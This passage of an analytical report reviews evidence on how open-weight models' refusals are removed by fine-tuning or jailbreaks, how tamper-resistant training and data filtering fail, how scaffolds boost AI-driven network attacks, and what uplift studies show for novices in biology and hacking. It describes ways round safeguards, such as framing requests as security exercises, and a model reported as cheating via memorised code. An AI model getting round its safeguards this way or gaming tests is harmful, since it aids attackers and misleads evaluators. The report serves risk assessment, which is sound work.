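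Evidence from other models also suggests that being larger doesn't protect a model. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3 70B on 64 harmful examples, it scored 0.93 for harmfulness, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.81.

The safety gap doesn't measure how much protection comes from a raw model being hard to use. Dombrowski and colleagues write in their project summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), that the toolkit is for chat models and might need adapting for raw ones. A raw model that repeats a harmful question has neither refused nor meaningfully complied. A fair comparison would need a third version of the model, tuned from the raw one to follow instructions but never trained to refuse. The difference between this version and the raw model would be due to difficulty of use,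 and the difference between it and the chat model would be due mostly to refusals.

### Making removal difficult on purpose

A developer who knows that refusals are easy to remove can try to make removal harder. Difficulty would then be a deliberate safeguard that developers can test. One approach is tamper-resistant training, in which developers change a model's weights so that later attempts to fine-tune it for harm fail or take longer. For example, they may simulate such attacks during training and reward the model for withstanding them.

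Hardening models against this has worked poorly so far. Hossain and colleagues tested five published versions of the Llama 3 8B chat model that other researchers had hardened in different ways. TAR, which uses simulated attacks, did best and reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it did so partly by making the model less capable. Before anyone attacked it, the hardened model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the original. Failure to give answers in the right format explains 8 points of that loss, and wrong answers explain the rest.

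Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences on three models each. Four left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on the Llama 3 chat model and Qwen3 8B. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, which is no better than guessing, and those models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama 3 chat model and had no effect on the other two models.

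The defences did better against a weak attack that used at most 64 training steps (small updates to the weights) and only 2% harmful examples. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a defence called Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the raw Llama 3 8B. Against the full-strength attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept harmfulness below 0.82 on any of the three models.

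A defence like that could still help a company that sells fine-tuning, because the company can remove most of the harmful examples and limit how long customers train. It might also protect against accidents, but an attacker who has the weights will use the stronger attack.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusals harder to remove. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), inventors of these defences often report that a model holds out for thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When outsiders attack, the best defences last several hundred steps, and ordinary safety training gives way within dozens. If cost rises in proportion to the number of steps, going from 50 steps to 500 would raise the cost of removal from $2.50 to $25, which would deter almost nobody who could pay the lower price.

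Making a model more resistant to fine-tuning also wouldn't necessarily stop someone from editing its weights directly. Casper and colleagues warn that defences that hold against one kind of tampering can fail against another. An attacker needs only one method that works, and in Hossain and colleagues' tests every model was vulnerable to at least one.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text, so that the model has little of that knowledge to share even if it complies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the main test of this idea, filtered out material related to biological threats and trained models on what remained.

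According to Casper and colleagues, the filtered models knew significantly less about these subjects and resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, far more than the several hundred that other defences withstood. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. For a model like the larger Olmo 3, whose base model cost about $2.2 million in computing, that would be less than $22,000. The filter also removed many harmless documents, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to use the model for legitimate biology.

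An attacker then has to restore knowledge drawn from years of research on viruses, which takes more than the handful of compliant answers that can switch off a refusal. Somebody has to find suitable texts and tell the good ones from the bad, and a person who needs a model's advice is badly placed to do that. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be. They give less weight to the computing cost, since even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

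Relearning costs more on a larger model because each training step does. If it costs $30 on a small model, it might cost $3,000 on one 100 times the size. A small group could still afford that and publish the result. So filtering probably multiplies the computing cost by more than tamper-resistant training does, and undoing it also takes expertise, but one capable person can still supply both the money and the expertise, and everyone else can then use the published model.

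An attacker can also get round the filter without any training. The *Deep Ignorance* models could answer questions on biological threats well if the prompt included a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. Models increasingly come with tools that search the web, so a user might not even have to find the text. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models that compares an ignorant model that has a search tool against a knowledgeable one. Human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, so the ignorant model may well miss things. But attaching a search tool would take an attacker much less effort than retraining the model.

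Filtering also works better for some kinds of harm than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field fairly durably, but has less effect on narrower scientific topics or on simple tendencies such as writing abusive text. Success also depends on the details, and one filter was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Hacking is particularly difficult to filter out because the skills needed to exploit a bug overlap with those needed to find and fix it, and a developer who wants a good coding model can't leave all of them out.

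A partial filter may therefore make little difference. In a hypothetical example, a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test. The developer removes cyberattack material from the new model's training text, which lowers its score from 90% to 80%. The failure rate doubles, but the new model still succeeds far more often than the old one.

For an attacker who can retry freely, the filter makes only a small difference. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the unfiltered model would need an average of 1.11 attempts per success and the filtered one 1.25, or about 12% more. The predecessor would have needed 3.3, so a filter like this would undo only a little of the advantage attackers gained from the new model's general improvement. This calculation understates the filter's effect if the additional failures are tasks the filtered model can never do, since retrying would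 then be useless, and overstates it if someone with the weights could retrain the model on the missing material for a few thousand dollars.

### Difficulty that users can't share

Attackers can share the cost of all these workarounds. Some proposals avoid this by not releasing a complete, working model. Casper and colleagues discuss these proposals mainly as steps toward a full release, during which the developer can watch for misuse and still change its plans.

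A developer might publish most of a model's layers but keep the rest on its own server, so that every user has to connect to that server to run the model. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this becomes as the developer hides more. The model also runs more slowly because it has to exchange data with the server for every word. The developer could also tie the model to approved hardware, though smaller legitimate users might not be able to get the equipment. Encryption could in principle let people hold a model's weights without being able to run them on their own, but existing methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

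## How much skill do scaffolds and jailbreak tools replace?

Someone with a knowledgeable model that never refuses still has to operate it. They must break the job into parts, run the commands the model suggests, notice when one fails and decide what to try next. A scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop, takes over much of this work. If the model does refuse, the user can try a ready-made jailbreak (an input that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse) instead of having to devise one.

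### What a scaffold does

A language model only writes text, so it can't open a file or run a program on its own. A scaffold gives the model a list of available tools and the format for requesting them. When the model writes a request in that format, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. For example, to find the driest month in a gardening club's twelve monthly files of rainfall readings, the model can request each file through the scaffold and then compare the readings.

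| Step | What happens | What a person would otherwise need |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model decides to add up each file and compare the totals | Knowing how to break up the job |
| Call a tool | The model writes a short program and the scaffold runs it | Programming, and using a command line |
| Read the result | The output shows an error in the file for June | Understanding error messages |
| Correct | The model sees that June's readings have decimal commas and changes the program | Tracing a fault to its cause |
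| Repeat | The scaffold keeps the loop going until there are twelve totals | Patience, and keeping track of what is done |

The club secretary only has to ask the question and judge whether the answer is plausible.

A scaffold works only if the model follows the format it requires. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the DeepSeek and Llama 3 models tried in hacking scaffolds didn't follow instructions and couldn't run commands correctly. A raw model would presumably do worse, so a scaffold is more useful after instruction tuning than as a substitute for it.

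Much of the benefit comes from correcting mistakes. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model has a chance p of getting each one right on one try. If it notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, its chance of finishing the task rises from p¹⁰ to (1 − (1 − p)²)¹⁰.

| Chance of success per try | Finishes with one try per step | Finishes with a second try where needed |
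|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 39% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |

The weaker model becomes almost 14 times as likely to finish, while the stronger one gains much less because it already made few mistakes. Real models don't detect every mistake and often repeat the ones they make, so the true gains are smaller.

### Improving a model without retraining it

Researchers noticed early that software around a model could make up for a good deal of training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as tools, better prompts, scaffolds and ways of choosing the best of several answers. To compare them, they estimated each technique's "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more computing a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement. If a web browser raises a model's score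 as much as training with five times the computing would, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they reviewed improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. For the larger Olmo 3, a fivefold increase would cost almost $9 million extra. Fine-tuning a model to use such a technique typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. They concluded that these improvements would be hard to govern because so many people could make them.

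Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains from published results and ran no experiments. Each technique helps with only some tasks, so a gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model 20 times better in general.

### Putting expertise into software

Singer and colleagues studied attacks in which an intruder has to move through several computers to reach valuable data, one of the harder jobs in hacking. They built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines each, some based on reports of real breaches. They counted an attack as successful if it captured at least one key machine or set of data.

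Earlier systems mostly let the model write commands one by one. The best of these, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and a prompt the team had written with a specialist at a leading AI company, succeeded on only 3 of the 40 networks. In a closer study of ten networks, this system completed between 1% and 30% of the necessary tasks, depending on the model. The models did irrelevant work, got commands wrong and lost track of what they were doing as the record of earlier steps grew longer.

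In Incalmo, the team's own scaffold, the model chooses the next task in general terms, such as surveying part of the network, and specialised programs carry it out. Other software records the information gathered and the machines under the attacker's control, so the model doesn't have to search a long transcript for them. With the same Claude model, Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model use. Incalmo also succeeded on most networks with smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3.5, and Singer and colleagues found that the scaffold's design mattered more than the model's size.

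The expertise didn't disappear. People who knew how professional attackers work had written it into the specialised programs, where an operator could use it without having it. Nor does software seem to be enough without a model. Caldera, a popular attack tool that has more than 1,000 built-in actions but uses no language model, also got almost nowhere on the ten networks. (Its actions aren't the same as Incalmo's programs, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

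Incalmo used only known weaknesses, so we can infer little from the result about finding new ones. But anyone can download the code. The team argues that such tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers, and that defenders need cheap ways to test their own networks. That seems fair for companies that will run these tests, but many of the networks attackers could target belong to organisations that won't.

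### What $36 of computing buys

Incalmo took experts to build. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how far someone could improve a hacking agent without expert help or a stronger model. They started with an existing scaffold and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open-weight chat model trained for programming, and limited themselves to eight hours of computing on one data-centre graphics card, for less than $36. They tested the agent on 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students, in which solving a puzzle reveals hidden text.

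They tried five kinds of improvement:

- making fresh attempts at the same puzzle
- allowing more rounds of action and feedback in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure
- training the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at other puzzles
- having the model redesign the scaffold's workflow

The original agent solved 58% of the puzzles on an average attempt. The best use of the budget raised this success rate by more than 40%, to above 81%. Rewriting the prompt worked best and required only one extra piece of writing by the model between attempts. Training the model on its own successes also helped, but too much training made its attempts so similar that extra attempts were less useful.

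The 40% figure needs some care because the starting score allows one attempt per puzzle, while the best score allows several. If the model had a 58% chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt, a second attempt alone would raise the total to 82%. Repetition helps less than that because some puzzles are easy for the model and others are nearly impossible. But a large part of the gain still comes from allowing several attempts, which an attacker doesn't always get.

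Wei and colleagues make the same distinction. An attacker who has copied a program to their own computer can try to break it a thousand times unnoticed, while one at a login page may be locked out after a few wrong guesses. At the login page, the agent has to be skilled before it starts, and improving it beforehand through training or redesign took more computing than retrying. Scaffolds therefore replace skill most easily where failures have no consequences and success is obvious, which is seldom true of laboratory work.

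Wei and colleagues argue that their methods could help less sophisticated attackers because the methods require no expert knowledge of hacking. Someone who can set up the experiment is still needed, but the setup has to be done only once. In this case, a group of university researchers did it.

### Do stronger models still need elaborate scaffolds?

By 2026, the best models could do much of what Incalmo had to do for Claude Sonnet 4. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview could turn software flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete one. *Frontier LLMs Now Autonomously Breach Corporate Networks in AISI Cyber Tests* (Bansal) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network,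 which no AI system had done before.

Open-weight models are also starting to make tools that a scaffold's designer might once have had to supply. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks, each with many dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model wrote and repaired its own scripts and monitoring tools along the way.

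Irregular also found a reason to discount some tests of this kind. In a separate exercise, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Code memorized from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorized the original version can spot a planted flaw much more easily by comparing the two, which it can't do when the flaw has been there from the start.

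Anthropic's trials of GLM-5.3 show how little human attention a model may now need to build an attack. In one trial, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash information about two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined them into a reliable attack in eight hours. *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this took about 20 minutes of the researcher's attention. In another trial, a researcher gave the full GLM-5.3 a copy of a popular browser but no known flaws. Within a day, the model had found several new ones and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

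The people giving these instructions were security researchers who knew which flaws were worth trying together, what a finished attack should do and how to check that it worked. Twenty minutes of their work may include decisions that a newcomer couldn't make in a week, so the figure is a better measure of how much labour the model saved than of how much knowledge it replaced.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI describe a set-up meant to mimic an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to attack each new version of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, with about $1,000 of computing for each. When an approach failed, the model diagnosed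 the crash and tried another.

However, the imaginary hacker had a lot of help. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six successful attacks. Someone who received the finished set-up would pay only the $1,000, but the set-up might not stay useful for long. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on an additional unpublished flaw, which Firefox's developers fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. A similar effort against Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, so expertise probably still matters against a harder target.

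None of these tests seems to have compared a simple scaffold with an elaborate one on the same tasks, so they don't settle the question. Strong models most likely still need a loop and some tools, because without them they can't run anything or see the results, but they probably gain less from having experts plan the work for them. If so, some of the skill built into Incalmo is now in the models' weights, and a person who downloads GLM-5.3 gets it without looking for a good scaffold.

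### Measuring the effort of a jailbreak

Jailbreaks replace a different kind of skill, that of getting a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. How much protection refusals give depends on how long a jailbreak takes to find, how many tasks it works on and how good the model's answers are with the jailbreak.

Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that could help with hacking, along with an explanation of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it hosts. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four things determine the rating:

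- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks and targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can get hold of it

A jailbreak gets the maximum score for the last of these if it is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or a trusted researcher has kept it confidential.

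The scale usefully separates skill with AI from skill at hacking. A jailbreak may be easy for anyone to use but give answers so unreliable that only an expert could pick out the good ones. Anthropic would then give the jailbreak a lower capability score, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement the model was supposed to provide.

GLM-5.3's refusals take very little skill to get round. Ament and colleagues presented their work as a security exercise, as Anthropic did in some of its trials. No provider's safeguards stopped Ament and colleagues, including Z.ai's own. Irregular used the released version of the model and met no refusals. Safeguards on other hosted models can be much harder to get round. Singer and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's GPT-5 or its "o" series because a safeguard on the public API prevented the models from carrying out attacks.

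### The jailbreak tax

Getting an answer isn't the same as getting a good one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when a jailbreak gets it to answer. It is hard to grade answers to truly dangerous questions, so they trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, and then tried eight kinds of jailbreak. They define the tax as

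tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

where "before" means the original model without the added refusals, and "after" counts only questions that the jailbroken model answered. A tax of 0 means that the jailbreak did no damage, and a tax of 1 means that every answer was wrong.

In the worst result, a jailbreak reduced a model's accuracy on mathematics by 92% relative to its normal level. In one test, the 70-billion-parameter model normally solved 94% of a set of grade-school problems, but under one jailbreak it solved only about 8% of those it answered, a relative drop of 91%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing also largely preserved accuracy, so a person who has the weights can usually avoid the loss.

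Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the refusals that Anthropic had trained into it. They reworded math problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, and kept only those that the model could solve when the same problem mentioned unicorns or magic potions. Some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, and the accuracy loss was at most 26%. This test is closer to what a real attacker faces, and the loss is much smaller than the headline figure.

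Larger models didn't have a lower tax, and a jailbreak's success rate gave no clear indication of how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Counting only how often a jailbreak gets an answer can therefore be misleading. In a hypothetical example, a model is normally right 80% of the time. A jailbreak that always gets an answer but has a tax of 90% gives the user a correct answer 8% of the time. Another that gets past the refusals only 20% of the time but has no tax gives the user a correct answer 16% of the time.

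The second jailbreak is also easier to use because the user sees a refusal when it fails and can try again, whereas the first fails by giving a fluent wrong answer. In one of Nikolić and colleagues' examples, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but misapplied some pay rises in a middle step and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20. Users who needed the model to do the sum probably won't catch the error, so the jailbreak tax harms people without expertise most. The exception is work such as hacking, where an attacker can often test the result.

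### Sharing and patching

Finding a jailbreak may take an expert months, but the result is usually a piece of text or a small program. The finder can post it online or build it into a web page where users type their requests. Those users don't need to know why the jailbreak works, or even that the page is using one.

Sharing a jailbreak for a hosted model also reveals it to the provider. Anthropic runs a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and it can change its classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses, without releasing a new model. One update protects against everyone who relies on the old method. Attackers therefore have a reason to keep good jailbreaks private, which limits how many unskilled people can benefit from them. Some jailbreaks will last longer because they exploit something so basic to the model that a fix would take a long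 time, and Anthropic's draft allows a higher rating for these.

This protection depends on the provider looking for misuse and acting on it, and Ament and colleagues' experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that some don't. Open-weight models lack it altogether. Z.ai can train its next model to resist a jailbreak, but it can't change the copies already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on them today will still work in five years, even if its finder publishes it.

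Open-weight models also make some jailbreaks of hosted models matter less. Anthropic illustrates its scale for rating jailbreaks with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By the same reasoning, once a downloadable model can carry out an attack, getting a hosted model to do it gives an attacker little they couldn't already get.

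## Do people without expertise do better with an easier model?

The tests of scaffolds and jailbreaks mostly measured what models did when researchers operated them. Finding out whether untrained people accomplish more with an easier model requires experiments on people. Researchers call these experiments uplift studies, where "uplift" means the improvement that a model brings.

### How an uplift study works

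The researchers give every participant the same task and choose at random who may use a model. The rest, the control group, have only the internet. Random choice matters because people who take up a model on their own may be keener or better with computers, and might have done better anyway. Graders who don't know which group a piece of work came from then score it, and

uplift = average score with a model and the internet − average score with the internet alone

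The control group needs internet access because a would-be attacker has it too. OpenAI argues in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) that the relevant measure is improvement over existing resources. Without an internet-only group, the measured benefit of a model includes everything a search engine would have supplied.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitute tasks, such as writing a plan, breaking into a simulated network or carrying out a laboratory procedure with harmless material. Each substitute leaves out part of a real attack. A written plan, for instance, doesn't show whether its author could carry it out.

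Uplift also depends on the user. A specialist may gain nothing because the model only repeats what they know, and so may a beginner who can't tell its good advice from its bad.

The answer matters for AI companies' safety policies, some of which focus on novices. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk tier of its safety framework, and that its warning about biological weapons was especially about people with little or no scientific expertise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level partly because it had found notable uplift for novices in its own small trials.

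If a threshold is defined by how much a model helps novices, whether a model crosses it depends partly on how easy the model is to use. Suppose a model contains the information needed to do something dangerous, but only a specialist can get a correct answer out of it. It stays below the threshold because it doesn't help novices. Instruction tuning or a better interface could then push it over without adding any knowledge. A raw model might therefore pass such a test only because it is hard to use, and one capable person could make it easy for everybody to use.

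### Early trials of written plans

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, describe a hackathon with 17 participants, who ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants pretended to be terrorists and tried to learn how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic. They typed openly malicious requests into two versions of Llama 2 70B side by side. One was Meta's chat version. The other had been tuned to answer anything. (The study calls the chat version "Base", but it was not a raw model.)

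The chat version nearly always refused, and the unrestricted one nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, nobody had all the information they needed, though one participant came very close. All but one participant said the unrestricted version was much more helpful.

The hackathon had no internet-only group, and participants could search the web. It therefore shows that removing refusals made Llama 2 provide more information, but not that Llama 2 got anyone further than a search engine would have. OpenAI later made this criticism of several early studies, including this one. Gopal and colleagues had partly answered it in advance. They claimed only that models make the information easier to find and understand, not that it was unavailable elsewhere, and they added that "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". That is plausible, but the hackathon didn't measure whether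 ease changed what anyone did.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, did include an internet-only group. At the research organisation RAND, they formed 12 teams of three and gave each team seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to plan a biological attack in one of four imaginary scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chat model from summer 2023. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, and the researchers combined the scores for biology and operations as

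viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

so that a plan scoring 8 on one and 2 on the other got 4 instead of 5. A brilliant idea for delivering something that the team couldn't make was worth little.

The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No plan was good enough to support an effective attack. With only 12 teams, the published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8, so Mouton and colleagues could have missed a real benefit. One of the two models also refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, so the result partly reflects that model's safety training.

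Most of these teams had members with relevant experience of biology and of language models. Mouton and colleagues added two teams with little of either. Both had a model, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. A third added team, made up of people skilled at jailbreaks, got the highest score, 5.24. However, its members succeeded mainly by carefully reading scientific papers. The experts also didn't formally discuss its plan, a step that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put its score below the best ordinary team's 5.11.

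OpenAI's trial had 100 participants. Half had doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and half were at student level, with at least one university course in biology. Within each half, 25 people chosen at random could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five written questions about stages of creating a biological threat. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts with only the internet, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

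The experts gained more than the students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its safeguards. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts'. The experts may have gained more because they asked better questions or because their model answered them. Giving some of the students the research version would have separated these explanations, but OpenAI allowed only vetted experts to use it, under supervision and with their phones confiscated.

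### Novices in a real laboratory

All of this work was limited to text. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. All participants received four hours of training in using language models.

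The tasks used safe materials but resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing harmless virus particles. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so.

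With so few successes, the trial could have missed quite a large effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting such an increase. They had planned for much higher rates, around 19% without models and 40% with them.

The difference between the groups is clearer in partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks, a larger share of the people with models got that far.

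After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than one planned in advance, but it suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave novices some help and probably didn't triple their chances.

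### Novices and testers at a computer

Models helped more when the whole task took place on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and programming tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with models or only without them. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which are of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

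Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the claim. The figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of accuracies. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times. That is a large improvement, but novices with models were still wrong more than 80% of the time.

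On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 28% and experts without them scored 22%, so the novices did better than people with years of training, at least at answering questions. About 90% of the novices with models gave no sign of trouble with refusals or other safeguards, a big change from the RAND teams' experience two years earlier.

The models didn't help, however, on a long virology problem for which everyone received the scientific paper describing the key method. The control group scored 58%, compared with 53% for the group with models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of a model's usual value lies in finding the right source, which everyone here already had. The comparison is shaky because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some of the models refused. But it suggests that models helped these novices partly by saving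 them hours of searching for the right document.

The best trial in hacking tested people who already knew something about it. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They matched 40 participants in pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code, a popular scaffold, running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network and earned points for each weakness they demonstrated.

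| | With the model | Without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Participants with a finding inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Participants who attacked targets they had been told to leave alone | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with the model did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the best score came from someone without one. This is roughly what we would expect if the model supplied skill that the top performers already had. But all 40 participants got into the outer part of the network, which complete beginners probably couldn't have done, so the trial doesn't show how much the model would help someone who has never attacked a computer. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares a beginner's progress with an AI agent to that of people who attempted a national hacking competition,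 and reports that the agent made it easier to get started. A comparison with other beginners, randomly assigned to work without the agent, would be better evidence of how much it helped.

### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

The weak laboratory result has two main possible explanations. One is that novices fail because they lack hands-on skill, which text can't supply. Biologists call this skill tacit knowledge, and it includes keeping a sample free of contamination and seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy. If so, a model could become much easier to use and give better information without making a novice much more dangerous. In the earlier cost model, p, the chance of completing the remaining steps, would stay low.

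Participants' opinions support this reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, presumably because videos show people what to do with their hands. Over the eight weeks, participants who had models came to find them less helpful, while those without came to think that models would have helped them more.

The history of terrorism is also consistent with this. OpenAI was surprised at how easily its participants found step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips online, and reasoned that something other than information must be holding attackers back. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of about 210,000 terrorist attacks over half a century, only 36 of which used a biological weapon. Lack of skill could explain this, but it's also possible that most terrorists never wanted a biological weapon when bombs and guns were available.

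On the other reading, the models were too unreliable and the participants didn't know how to use them. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong way to join them. A beginner who follows such advice will fail even with good manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

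The results for individual tasks support this second reading more than one might expect. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half the participants without a model managed it. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, which required choosing the right materials and analysing genetic sequences. A person can do both at a desk, but the models often got them wrong. People with models asked for supplies sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

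The participants also didn't get the most out of the models. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model identify a problem that a beginner couldn't describe. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, weren't significantly more successful at growing cells, so four hours of general training may not have taught people how to use a model well.

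Most likely, bad advice stopped many people during the desk work and lack of practice stopped others in the laboratory, but the trial can't show how many people each problem stopped. Better models should help more with the first problem than the second. A test on old questions shows that a newer model's advice has improved, but not that novices would follow it correctly. Testing that requires repeating the laboratory trial with current models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company is in the early stages of running laboratory trials.

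In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use examples of models' answers to argue that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Hong and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because good answers from models did not reliably lead to finished laboratory work in their trial. But the trial tested students over one summer, so it doesn't rule out that a more persistent person could get further.

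Robots may also take over some of the hands-on work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA. If such robots become cheap, or companies rent them out without checking what customers make, the need for hands-on skill will be a weaker safeguard than it was in 2025.

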